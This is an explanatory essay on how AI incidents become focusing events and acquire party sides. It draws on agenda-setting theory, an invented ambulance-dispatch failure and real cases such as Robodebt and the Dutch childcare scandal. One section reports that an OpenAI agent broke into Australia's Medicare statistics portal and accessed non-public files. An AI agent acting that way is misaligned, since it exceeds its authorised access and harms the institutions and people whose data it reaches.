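# How Early AI Incidents Become Party Issues and Shape Regulation

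## What is a focusing event, and when is an issue partisan?

A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time and that raises an issue on the political agenda. The agenda is the short list of problems that officials are seriously working on. Oil spills, earthquakes and plane crashes are the standard examples of focusing events. Political scientists have studied such events since the 1980s, largely to find out why some disasters lead to new laws while others, just as deadly, lead only to a few weeks of news. The same question applies to AI incidents, which are events in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. In the United States, Democrats and Republicans may also come to disagree about what an incident means, which complicates the question.

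An invented accident can help explain these terms. The city of Port Ellery uses an AI system to dispatch its ambulances. One Friday night in October, after a faulty software update, the system sends almost every ambulance to the north side of the city for five hours, and eleven people on the south side die waiting. By Saturday noon, people across the country have heard recordings of their calls.

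### Three streams and a window

The usual account of how problems reach the agenda comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* drew on interviews with people who worked on health care and transportation policy. Kingdon described three largely independent streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, experts, congressional staff and interest groups develop proposals, often years before there is demand for them. The politics stream consists of elections, pressure from organised groups, and politicians' sense of the national mood. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable mood coincide. Policy entrepreneurs are people or groups who promote a proposal and wait for such a window or try to open one.

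Suppose a retired paramedic has spent six years asking Congress to make companies test emergency-dispatch software before they sell it. The Port Ellery deaths are the problem, and the paramedic's draft bill is the proposal. If the party in power happens to be looking for a consumer-safety cause that autumn, the policy window is open. If the same eleven people had died in the week a war began, Congress would probably not have taken up the bill.

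Kingdon's scheme is now widely used in the field. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 journal articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022. They also repeat earlier reviewers' complaint that researchers share Kingdon's vocabulary but not his definitions. The term "focusing event" is a good example of this problem.

### From a broad idea to a narrow one

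Kingdon used "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster, but also for a symbol that suddenly catches on and for a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine, though nothing happened on a particular day to make it so. Birkland's *After Disaster*, a 1997 book about earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, limited the term to disasters and gave it a definition that researchers could apply.

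*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reproduces that definition. The event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, so a near miss can count. The harm must fall, or threaten to fall, on a definable place or "community of interest", such as airline passengers or the users of one product. Policymakers and the public must also learn of the event "virtually simultaneously", which means insiders get no head start. The company that sold Port Ellery its dispatch system, for example, has no time to settle privately on an explanation with the regulator before voters hear of the deaths.

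Port Ellery meets every part of the definition. If the same software had instead added ninety seconds to each ambulance trip on the south side for three years, it might have killed more people, but it would not be a focusing event, because nobody could say when it happened. The harm would come to light, if at all, through what Kingdon called an indicator, a statistic that somebody tracks. He made the same point about transport, where a plane crash kills many people at once but the far more numerous road deaths are spread across many places and times. DeLeo and colleagues conclude on similar grounds that Covid-19 fits the definition badly. They also concede that no clear line separates events from indicators, since bad numbers that accumulate within a few months can have much the same effect as a sudden shock. Many harms from AI systems occur one user at a time, so this unclear boundary matters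 more for AI than for oil tanker accidents.

Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events. An event may have every listed feature and still change nothing, and nobody can tell how much it focused attention until its effects appear. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) describes the theory as entirely "retrodictive", meaning that it explains the past and does not forecast. His rule of thumb is to look at the two years after the event, though he grants that some effects come and go faster and others take much longer. By that rule, an AI incident from the summer of 2026 stays a potential focusing event until the summer of 2028, and calling it a turning point sooner would be a guess. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research in which policy windows tended to open only after several events had accumulated, so a second dispatch failure in another city, four months after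 Port Ellery, might do more than the first.

### An event becomes a symbol

In his early work, Birkland assumed that investigating a disaster narrows the range of plausible causes and remedies. In 2019 he took much of this back, calling his earlier view mechanistic and objecting that it had confused more attention and information with less ambiguity. He now argued that a large event also becomes a symbol, to which people in a policy dispute attach whatever meaning suits their goals.

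His main illustration is the attacks of September 11, 2001. The hijackers got weapons past airport checkpoints and through cockpit doors that did not lock. Congress dealt with both problems, but its response went beyond what the attacks had revealed. The aviation debate covered bomb detection, security controls on airport employees and many other ideas that had been circulating for years. The USA Patriot Act, the first big legislative response, combined criminal-justice measures that the political right had long wanted. The commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year later, after the main laws had passed. Much the same happened after the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School. People blamed guns, video games, parents and school budgets, and Congress settled on tougher penalties and money for school security, which were within its power.

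In Port Ellery, one group blames a company that sold untested software. The ambulance workers' union blames the mayor, who laid off the human dispatchers. A third camp says the city's purchasing office is incompetent and that private ambulance firms would have done better. Each is a problem definition, meaning an account of what went wrong, who is responsible and therefore what kind of remedy fits. Each also relies on a frame, a way of describing the issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. The phrase "untested software" draws attention to the manufacturer, while "laid-off dispatchers" draws attention to the budget.

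Birkland infers from this that people who want change should push as many ideas as they can right after the event, when ideas multiply. Later the range narrows as proposals turn out to be unconstitutional, expensive or unpopular, so defenders of the status quo mostly need to slow things down. He adds that change could become harder if an event made its cause unmistakable, because compromise needs some room for people to read the same event differently. The 2019 text is a conference paper marked as work in progress, and it reinterprets three cases from Birkland's earlier research. It offers hypotheses but does not test them.

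### Out of the specialists' hands

Most policy gets made with little public attention. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two American political scientists, call the officials, interest groups and experts who handle one area of policy a policy subsystem. Governments need subsystems because attention is scarce. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) explain in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that Congress and the president can take up only a few issues at a time, but thousands can move forward at once if each stays with its own specialists. Subsystems change policy in small steps.

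*Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) describes how insiders keep outsiders out of an issue by presenting the problem as largely solved, dull, or too technical for them to add anything. Officials depend on specialist groups for information whichever party governs, so such policy usually changes little under a new president or a new majority in Congress. Before the accident, a state board, three vendors and a handful of engineers set the standards for Port Ellery's dispatch software, and no newspaper had ever covered one of their meetings.

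After the accident, presidential candidates talk about dispatch software. Baumgartner and Jones call this higher level of politics macropolitics, where a modest push can grow as coverage prompts hearings, hearings prompt more coverage, and newcomers insist on a say. Their example is crime in the late 1960s, when press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say that reaching this level does not guarantee a major change, but that major changes seldom happen without it. Reaching it does not make an issue partisan either, but it does put the issue in front of party leaders, who have their own reasons to take sides.

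### Alarm, then boredom

Prominence rarely lasts. The economist Anthony Downs explained why in a 1972 essay on environmental politics, which Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints at length. Downs described five stages:

1. Experts worry about a problem that the public ignores.
2. Some dramatic event brings alarm, along with a cheerful confidence that the country can fix things quickly.
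3. People realise what a solution would cost, and that the arrangements behind the problem benefit many of them.
4. Interest fades, as some people get discouraged, others feel threatened and the rest get bored.
5. The issue enters a twilight of occasional revivals.

Port Ellery reaches the third stage when other cities learn that going back to human dispatchers would mean higher taxes and slower ambulances on an ordinary night.

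Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. The likely ones hurt a minority (usually under 15 percent of the population, by his estimate), stem from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and aren't exciting enough to hold the media's attention. Many harms from AI systems seem to fit this description.

Downs's fifth stage is less bleak than it sounds, because agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually outlive it. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested this using 2,071 changes in the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982. In the five policy areas where they could compare the decades before and after a peak, activity was on average 66 percent higher afterwards. They admit that counting agencies is a crude measure of policy, because a government can rearrange its offices without doing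 anything differently. They also point out that Downs never made clear whether people notice the costs before or after a law passes, which matters for any AI law. If Congress creates a dispatch-safety office in January and people notice the costs in June, the office will already have staff, a budget and clients who will defend it. If people notice the costs first, Congress may never create the office.

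### Four outcomes that people confuse

"The accident changed everything" can mean at least four things, and an event may bring about one without the next.

| Outcome | What to look for | Port Ellery |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | News stories, hearings, speeches in Congress | The deaths lead the news for nine days |
| Bills introduced | Proposals that legislators file | Members of Congress file fourteen bills |
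| Law enacted | A signed statute | One passes, and orders an agency to write testing rules |
| Durable policy | Rules still in force, enforced and substantially intact after power changes hands | A new president's appointees drop the rules, and the statute survives on paper |

Researchers sometimes blur the distinction between the first two rows. Birkland lists bill introductions as a measure of attention, along with newspaper articles and the number of witnesses at hearings. That is reasonable for his purpose, but filing a bill takes little effort, and fourteen bills may show only that fourteen legislators wanted to appear active.

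Public attention does not always lead lawmakers' attention. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a Brookings Institution report (Signé, 2026), describes a 2024 study by Schiff of AI as a topic on social media and in Congress. Public attention led lawmakers' attention when people discussed the economic side of AI, but not when they discussed its ethics.

Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, compared the United States, Belgium and Denmark over several decades. In all three, they found that institutional friction, the resistance that rules and procedures put up against change, grows as a proposal moves through the policy process. Signé reports a related refinement of Kingdon's theory, which separates the window for getting an issue onto the agenda from a later window for getting a decision. Vetoes and the number of seats each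 party holds matter most in the later window. Even a signed law may change little. DeLeo and colleagues warn that many statutes passed after disasters only increase funding for existing programmes, without anyone asking whether those programmes work.

### What makes an issue partisan

An issue is partisan to the extent that you can predict people's positions on it from their party. Party coding is the process by which people come to see an issue, or one position on it, as belonging to a party. Party cues, which are signals that a party or its leaders hold a position, drive much of this process. Supporters may then adopt that position. For example, when a well-known senator calls the Port Ellery testing bill "a gift to the unions," voters who had never thought about ambulance software can choose a side based on the senator's party.

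Polarization, a widening gap between positions, can occur among politicians, voters or both. Suppose that six months after the accident 48 of 50 Democratic senators vote for the testing bill and 47 of 50 Republicans vote against it, while a survey in the same week finds 71 percent of Democratic voters and 66 percent of Republican voters in favour. The politicians are polarized, but the voters are not. After another year of speeches, the survey figures are 74 and 41 percent. The gap among voters has grown from 5 points to 33, almost entirely because Republicans changed their views. Voters can also be split while two committee chairs from opposite parties write a bill together. Votes in Congress show divisions among politicians and opinion surveys show divisions among voters, so evidence about one is poor evidence about the other.

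A dispute can be bitter without being partisan. Birkland describes nuclear power policy as "extremely polarized" by the late 1970s, but the passage is about the industry, its regulators and the hearings they attended, and does not discuss Democrats or Republicans.

Issue ownership is the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than the other, and it doesn't require disagreement about what to do. Voters of both parties may want dispatch software tested and still trust Democrats more with consumer safety. Signé cites Cairney and Zahariadis, who propose that a measure stands a better chance when the governing party owns the issue, the measure suits the national mood and organised opposition is weak. Ownership also gives the other party a motive to redefine the problem. A Republican senator who expects to lose an argument about consumer safety might do better to present Port Ellery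 as a case of wasteful city government, and the two parties would then be debating different issues.

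## Which AI incidents have become focusing events, and which have not?

Port Ellery's software failed on a single night, and the whole country had heard by noon. Few real AI incidents have happened and become known that quickly. In the Netherlands and Australia, automated checks on benefit claims hurt people for years before most voters knew about them. The best-known British case began and ended within days in August 2020. Two more cases date from 2026: a missile strike on a school in Iran, in which the extent of AI's role is still disputed, and an AI agent's break-in at an Australian government portal. Some of these cases fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event far better than others, and the one that fits best led to the least new law.

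### Two slow scandals

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks their claims afterwards. During the 2010s it treated many small errors, such as a missing document or a shortfall in the parent's own contribution, as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's money. Tens of thousands of families got into financial trouble, some with debts they had no hope of repaying. From 2013 a self-learning risk model helped staff choose which claims to examine. Amnesty International (2021) reported in *Xenophobic Machines* that the model considered whether an applicant held Dutch citizenship. Officials who reviewed a high-scoring file got no explanation of the score.

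The harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal did not happen on a single date. Parents' lawyers, reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and a few members of parliament pieced it together over several years. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) cites the scandal as an example of what investigative journalists have brought to light. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee criticised ministers, civil servants, the courts and parliament itself in its report *Unprecedented Injustice*. Mark Rutte's government resigned on January 15, 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Rutte's party won, and the same four parties eventually formed the next government.

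Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used much cruder methods. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income the person had reported to the benefits agency every two weeks. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 between July and December, then lost the job and claimed benefits until June. The scheme divided A$13,000 by 26 fortnights and got A$500 for each, including those in which the student had truthfully reported earning nothing. The agency then sent a debt notice, and the student had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

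Australia's Robodebt scheme used a calculation simple enough for a spreadsheet, so it counts as an AI incident only under a broad definition, but Australians treat it as the standard warning about automated government. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated under the scheme was unlawful, and it later agreed to a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and compensation. The Labor Party, which had attacked the scheme from opposition, took office in May 2022 and set up a royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia. In July 2023 the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She also found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding.

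Both scandals fail two of Birkland's tests for a focusing event, because they were not sudden and policymakers and the public did not learn of the harm at the same time. Officials had years of complaints on file. A committee's report in The Hague and a court concession in Australia worked like focusing events instead. Each was a dated document that turned a long list of individual grievances into a single front-page story.

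### Four days in August

Britain cancelled school exams in 2020 because of Covid-19. For A-levels, the exams that decide university places, England's regulator Ofqual asked teachers to predict each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. A statistical model then adjusted the grades, mainly to match each school's results in previous years. On August 13 students learned that the model had lowered about 39 percent of the grades their teachers had proposed. Where a school entered only a few students in a subject, the teachers' grades stood, which helped fee-paying schools with small classes. A strong student at a school with a weak record could lose a university place because of earlier students' results.

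This case meets every part of the definition. The harm was sudden and rare, it fell on one definable group of teenagers, and ministers saw the anger at about the same time as everyone else, though they had a warning from Scotland, which had published its results nine days earlier. Students protested outside the Department for Education, and on August 17 the government dropped the model and restored the teachers' grades. Ofqual's head and the department's top civil servant soon lost their posts, while the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, remained in office for another year.

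No statute on algorithms followed. When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, Williamson promised to trust teachers instead of algorithms, and that settled the matter. The remedy was so quick and complete that nobody had much reason to keep pushing for policy change.

### A school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the opening day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. The strike was sudden, but its connection with AI emerged over months. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) had linked the two by late March. In July, members of Congress were still asking for the results of the military's inquiry (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The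 Pentagon had not published them by November 26, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026).

Most of what the public knows comes from officials who spoke to reporters. They blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings, cuts to the staff who worked on protecting civilians, and too much reliance on AI. The software, the American company Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines satellite, drone and radar data to identify possible targets. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

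Minab is a potential focusing event for the conduct of the war, but whether it becomes one for AI depends on which cause people come to accept. By Birkland's two-year rule of thumb, it will be too early to judge before February 2028.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks on its own, broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and accessed public and non-public files (Coker 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Ministers ordered an urgent review (Sandle 2026, *Australia's Medicare AI incident exposes growing challenge of controlling autonomous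 agents*). Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, later published emails and texts about the delays and the worry in Canberra (*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). By November the magazine was running the headline *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

Albanese described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The small harm doesn't rule it out as a focusing event, since a near miss can be one. The delay is a bigger problem for the definition, because OpenAI had weeks or months to prepare its account before any minister or voter knew about the incident. Yet the delay seems to have made the story bigger. A technical intrusion with minor effects would probably have interested specialists, but a foreign company that withheld information from a government gave the prime minister a reason to be angry.

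| Case | Victims | Suddenness | Who took the blame | Party sides | Law that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Tens of thousands of families | Slow, until the report of December 2020 | Ministers, officials, courts and parliament | Critics in both governing and opposition parties | Hardship clause in benefits law, compensation, later a public register of algorithms |
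| Robodebt | More than 400,000 benefit recipients | Slow, until the court case of November 2019 | Ministers and senior officials | Labor against the Liberal–National Coalition | Refunds, and a revived watchdog for administrative decisions in 2024 |
| English exam grades | Students behind about 39 percent of A-level grades | Immediate, on one morning | Ofqual, the education secretary and "the algorithm" | Labour against the Conservatives, but governments of several parties had used similar models | No statute, and the model lasted four days |
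| Minab school strike | More than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children | Immediate, though the link with AI took weeks | Old intelligence, staff cuts, ignored warnings and AI | Members of Congress against the Pentagon | No rule requiring a pause or audit as of July 2026 |
| Medicare portal | A government agency, with minor direct effects | Breach in June, disclosure in September | OpenAI, largely for the delay | A Labor government against a foreign company | An urgent review, with tougher rules under discussion in November |

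In these five cases, suddenness did not predict legal change. The two slow scandals led to inquiries, large payments and some new law, perhaps because after years of harm there were victims with lawyers and a long paper trail. The sudden exam fiasco led to a fast reversal. Five cases are too few to support a rule, and because all five are famous, the set is biased towards events that somebody managed to publicise.

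### Who or what gets the blame

The same facts can support a complaint about a machine or about a minister. The American political scientist Deborah Stone explained how people choose between such complaints in a 1989 article, *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*. A causal story is an account of how a harm came about and who should be held responsible for it. Stone sorted these stories by whether somebody guided the action and whether somebody intended the result.

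In a story of *intentional* cause, someone acted on purpose and meant the harm, as in oppression or fraud. In a story of *inadvertent* cause, someone acted on purpose but did not foresee the harm, and the usual charge is carelessness. *Accidental* causes are events that nobody guided or intended, and Stone included both earthquakes and machines that run amok. In a *mechanical* story, a machine or an obedient subordinate carries out someone's purpose, so the harm comes from something that worked as designed. Politics consists largely of trying to move a problem from one of these categories to another. People who want change try to show that a supposed accident was somebody's decision, and those who made the decision describe it as bad luck.

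In August 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told schoolchildren that "a mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results, as if the software had malfunctioned. But ministers had instructed Ofqual to keep grades roughly in line with earlier years, and its model did that. The critics' better argument was a mechanical story, in which the government chose to protect the national distribution of grades at the expense of individual students and the software carried out that choice. Students who chanted abuse at "the algorithm" outside the department came close to supporting Johnson's account.

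Opponents of Robodebt could point to a named minister, a cabinet submission and legal advice that officials had disregarded, so nobody needed to argue about the software. In the Dutch case, the model's use of nationality mattered a great deal to the charge of discrimination. But the harshest part of the system was a rule, written by people and upheld by judges until 2019, that made families repay whole years of allowance. Blame is more likely to fall on officials when documents show that they made the decision.

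People tend to blame an AI system when they can see it fail for themselves. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted two long pictures, each with Barack Obama's face at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell's at the other, to see which face the site's automatic cropping would keep. It kept McConnell both times. The post went viral, and other users repeated the test with their own pictures, including one with characters from *The Simpsons*. Shaffer Shane (2023), in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'*, argues that the format mattered as much as the fault. Anyone could repeat the test, a screenshot of the result needed no explanation, and the result located the racism in the algorithm itself instead of in the people and technology around it. That made the remedy obvious. Twitter dropped the cropping algorithm and said that it had been wrong to let any algorithm choose whose face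 to show. Although nobody lost money or liberty, the case led a company to act faster than many more serious ones have.

Governments can also more easily blame a separate company, particularly a foreign one. No Australian official had chosen to let an OpenAI agent into the Medicare portal, so the government could present itself as a victim. *On using crises to shift political will for AI*, a LessWrong essay, makes a related point about victims, contrasting the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which many people saw as a problem between two AI companies, with a hypothetical attack on an institution that ordinary people depend on. Medicare is such an institution, and ministers reacted publicly even though the damage was slight.

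The Minab school strike shows how much accounts of one incident can vary. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article by a writer openly hostile to the Trump administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the unpublished review. The article lists flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, but its headline mentions only AI. That is a strange choice for an opponent of the president, since the staffing cuts are the part the administration would have to answer for directly. "Overreliance on AI" is also a criticism of the people who relied on it. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) focuses on institutions and criticises the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after an attack does grave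 harm to civilians. By November, Palantir was also promoting its own account of what its software does, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described the company's new emphasis on civilian protection in its dealings with a divided Washington.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and found that knowing who developed or operated a system did not bring more accountability. Companies often blamed someone else. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running articles by invented authors, said that an outside supplier had vouched for them. When a hospital algorithm for detecting sepsis made far more errors than its maker had advertised, the maker replied that customers could adjust it. The study found only five official statements that companies had volunteered, and none explained in any detail what the company had learned. Demand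 for new law was strongest where nobody could identify a culprit, mostly in cases of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. That finding rests on few cases, because only 48 incidents had any recorded response.

### What the databases miss

Most AI incidents never reach a cabinet meeting. Incident databases are the closest thing to a record of those that might have become focusing events but did not. Volunteers submit news stories to the AI Incident Database, and editors review them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to sort news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, a gap that shows how much the totals depend on method.

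Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. The incident has to be detectable, somebody has to recognise it as a failure of AI, and a record has to survive. Then the record must reach a person willing to report it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. The chances of passing each filter multiply, so modest differences between types of harm become large. If one type of harm has an 80 percent chance of passing each filter, about 26 percent of cases get through. Halving that chance to 40 percent lets through only 0.4 percent, about 64 times fewer.

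A chatbot that says something shocking to an English-speaking American will probably attract public attention, especially if the exchange goes viral and the company issues a statement. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a case at the other extreme, in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country quietly penalises people from certain postcodes until somebody replaces it. The Dutch childcare allowance scandal would have looked much the same without reporters and stubborn members of parliament.

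Some database definitions favour sudden harm. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), two of the main databases define an incident as a single event, and one of them, the AIAAIC Repository, specifies that it must be "sudden". Birkland also describes focusing events as sudden, so a researcher who looks for them in such a database is searching records already filtered for that trait. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that incident records can miss harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence. All of its records come through journalists, lawyers, regulators or platforms, and none from a child.

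Geography and fame also affect which incidents get recorded. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) puts the American share of AIAAIC incidents at 46.9 percent, compared with 6.5 percent for Britain and 5.9 percent for China. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Some of the pattern is due to one person's effort. An editor at the AI Incident Database (2026) described running concentrated searches of Balkan and south-east European news for cases the project had missed. A rise in recorded incidents from that region would then reflect the editor's searches more than the region's software.

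Researchers can measure the distortion in media-based incident counts where a government requires reports. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the media-based AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The database never recorded more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22. The monthly counts were also only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect positive one. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which could easily be chance.

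A rising count of reported AI incidents can mean more harm, more use of AI, or more interest from reporters. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public attention to AI brings in more reports, but that individual failures stop being news as the systems become routine. The count could then fall while the harm grows.

Politicians rarely see such caveats. Abraham and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline about fraud on an industrial scale that included the words "study finds". The newspaper had presented an informal comment on a collection of news stories as a study's finding, and its own article could now be added to that collection.

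For a long time, American federal officials paid little attention to AI incidents. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* analysed 63 strategic AI documents that the government selected between 2016 and 2020, and found minimal attention to focusing events or statistics about social and ethical harm. However, Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, credit high-profile incidents with driving policy shifts in this period, such as the pushback against discriminatory algorithms in British visa decisions, and mention an Illinois law on AI in video job interviews. These were narrow changes by particular governments, and none made it necessary for national parties to take a position on AI.

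### Did the parties fight over the machine?

In the Netherlands the parties had little reason to divide over algorithms, since so many of them shared the blame. Four parties governed together when the scandal broke, and Labour had been in the previous coalition. Labour's leader, Lodewijk Asscher, a former minister of social affairs, resigned the day before the cabinet did. Two of the most persistent critics were Renske Leijten of the left-wing Socialist Party and Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat whose own party was in government. Omtzigt later founded New Social Contract, which campaigned on decent and competent government, won 20 of 150 seats in 2023 and lost them all in 2025. Because a new party can enter the Dutch parliament with under one percent of the vote, people angry about how the state behaves can form their own party without having to join the left or the right.

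British parties took sides over the exam results, as government and opposition usually do. But Labour could hardly oppose grading models on principle, because the Welsh government it led had used one too, as had the Scottish National Party government in Edinburgh and the power-sharing government in Belfast. All four governments reversed course within a week of each other. The dispute in London was about how badly Williamson had handled the matter.

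Australia is a difficult case for any theory that rests on the number of parties. Two blocs dominate its politics, much as in the United States, and Robodebt divided them sharply over who had broken the law and who had known. Coalition ministers defended their record by replying that earlier Labor governments had also averaged incomes, an argument that implied no particular view of automation. When the Medicare breach came, a Labor government demanded answers about AI from a company, but its earlier campaign against Robodebt had not committed it to a position on AI companies.

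The argument in Congress over Minab has so far been about competence and honesty, specifically the Pentagon's secrecy and the conduct of a war. The American press, meanwhile, has begun to divide over what AI itself does wrong. Allaham and colleagues sorted 7,893 articles from 69 American news sites, published between 2022 and 2024, by the site's political leaning and the type of AI risk. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1 percent of articles from right-leaning sites and 24.9 percent from left-leaning ones. Right-leaning sites wrote about Google's Gemini drawing America's founders as people of colour and about chatbots that favoured the left, while left-leaning sites wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a false facial recognition match.

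The sample covers news sites rather than parties, and only articles that were free to read. Still, the finding suggests that each side can have its own AI incidents, in which case no single event has to focus everyone's attention. The Gemini pictures were a viral embarrassment that injured nobody, yet they were as useful to one side of American politics as a wrongful arrest was to the other.

The number of parties may matter less than who was running the system. In the Dutch, British and Robodebt cases, a government used an algorithm on its own citizens, so voters could hold it responsible at the next election. The incidents that divide American news sites mostly involve private products. No party has to answer for those, so each side can treat them as evidence about the technology and the people who make it. Michigan provides a rough test, because its case resembled Robodebt on a smaller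 scale but happened in a two-party country. Between 2013 and 2015, under a Republican governor, the state's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused about 40,000 people. Those accused went to court, and the state eventually agreed to pay $20 million, but the case never became a national dispute between Republicans and Democrats over AI.

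## How does a new issue acquire party sides?

When people in Michigan took the state's fraud-detection system to court, neither national party had a position on automated decisions. Most new issues start this way. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied how AI began to acquire party positions in American state legislatures, which considered about 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022 while Congress did little. They conclude that the early agreement between the parties depended on how sponsors described a problem, what rule they proposed, who testified, and which existing area of policy the bill seemed to belong to, rather than on the technology itself.

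### Four triggers

Jacobson and colleagues call these choices partisan triggers because any of them can remind legislators of an argument their parties are already having. The paramedic's bill on ambulance software in the invented city of Port Ellery could set off all of them.

The way a sponsor defines the problem can give a new issue party sides. For example, if the sponsor complains that nobody outside the company can see how the software ranks emergency calls, the complaint is new and neither party has a record on it. If the sponsor says instead that the software sends ambulances later to Black neighbourhoods, legislators recognise a dispute about racial discrimination, in which most of them took sides years ago.

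The kind of rule a bill proposes can have the same effect. A requirement to publish test results places little burden on anyone, but a new agency that licenses the software and fines the companies raises the question of how large government should be, which divides Republicans from Democrats on almost any subject.

Stakeholders are the groups that publicly support or oppose a bill. If chambers of commerce testify on one side and civil-rights organisations on the other, a legislator can guess how each party will vote without reading the bill. Testimony from emergency doctors or computer scientists is a much weaker clue.

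The last trigger is the policy subsystem that handles the issue. If a city has laid off its human dispatchers, legislators may treat a bill on AI dispatch as a matter of labour relations rather than emergency medicine. The bill then goes to people who fight about unions every year instead of people who rarely fight along party lines.

AI touches so many fields that a sponsor often has some choice over which policy area a proposal falls under. Jacobson and colleagues call the deliberate use of this choice "subsystem shopping." The sponsor looks for the policy area where the proposal will meet the least resistance, then chooses the description, the rule and the witnesses to fit. Political scientists already used the term "venue shopping" for taking a dispute to the most favorable institution, such as a court after the legislature has rejected a proposal. In subsystem shopping, the institution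 may stay the same.

### What legislators said they wanted

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed a short questionnaire about AI to 7,355 state legislators. They received replies from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent. The parties gave similar answers to general questions. Of all respondents, 65 percent said it was better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 96 percent agreed that AI needed careful management. The parties differed more on particular rules and uses.

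| Share of legislators who | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| See AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a data-privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation of AI | 67% | 38% |
| See more risk than benefit in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| See more risk than benefit in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| See more risk than benefit in automating work | 30% | 18% |
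| See more risk than benefit in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| See more risk than benefit in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

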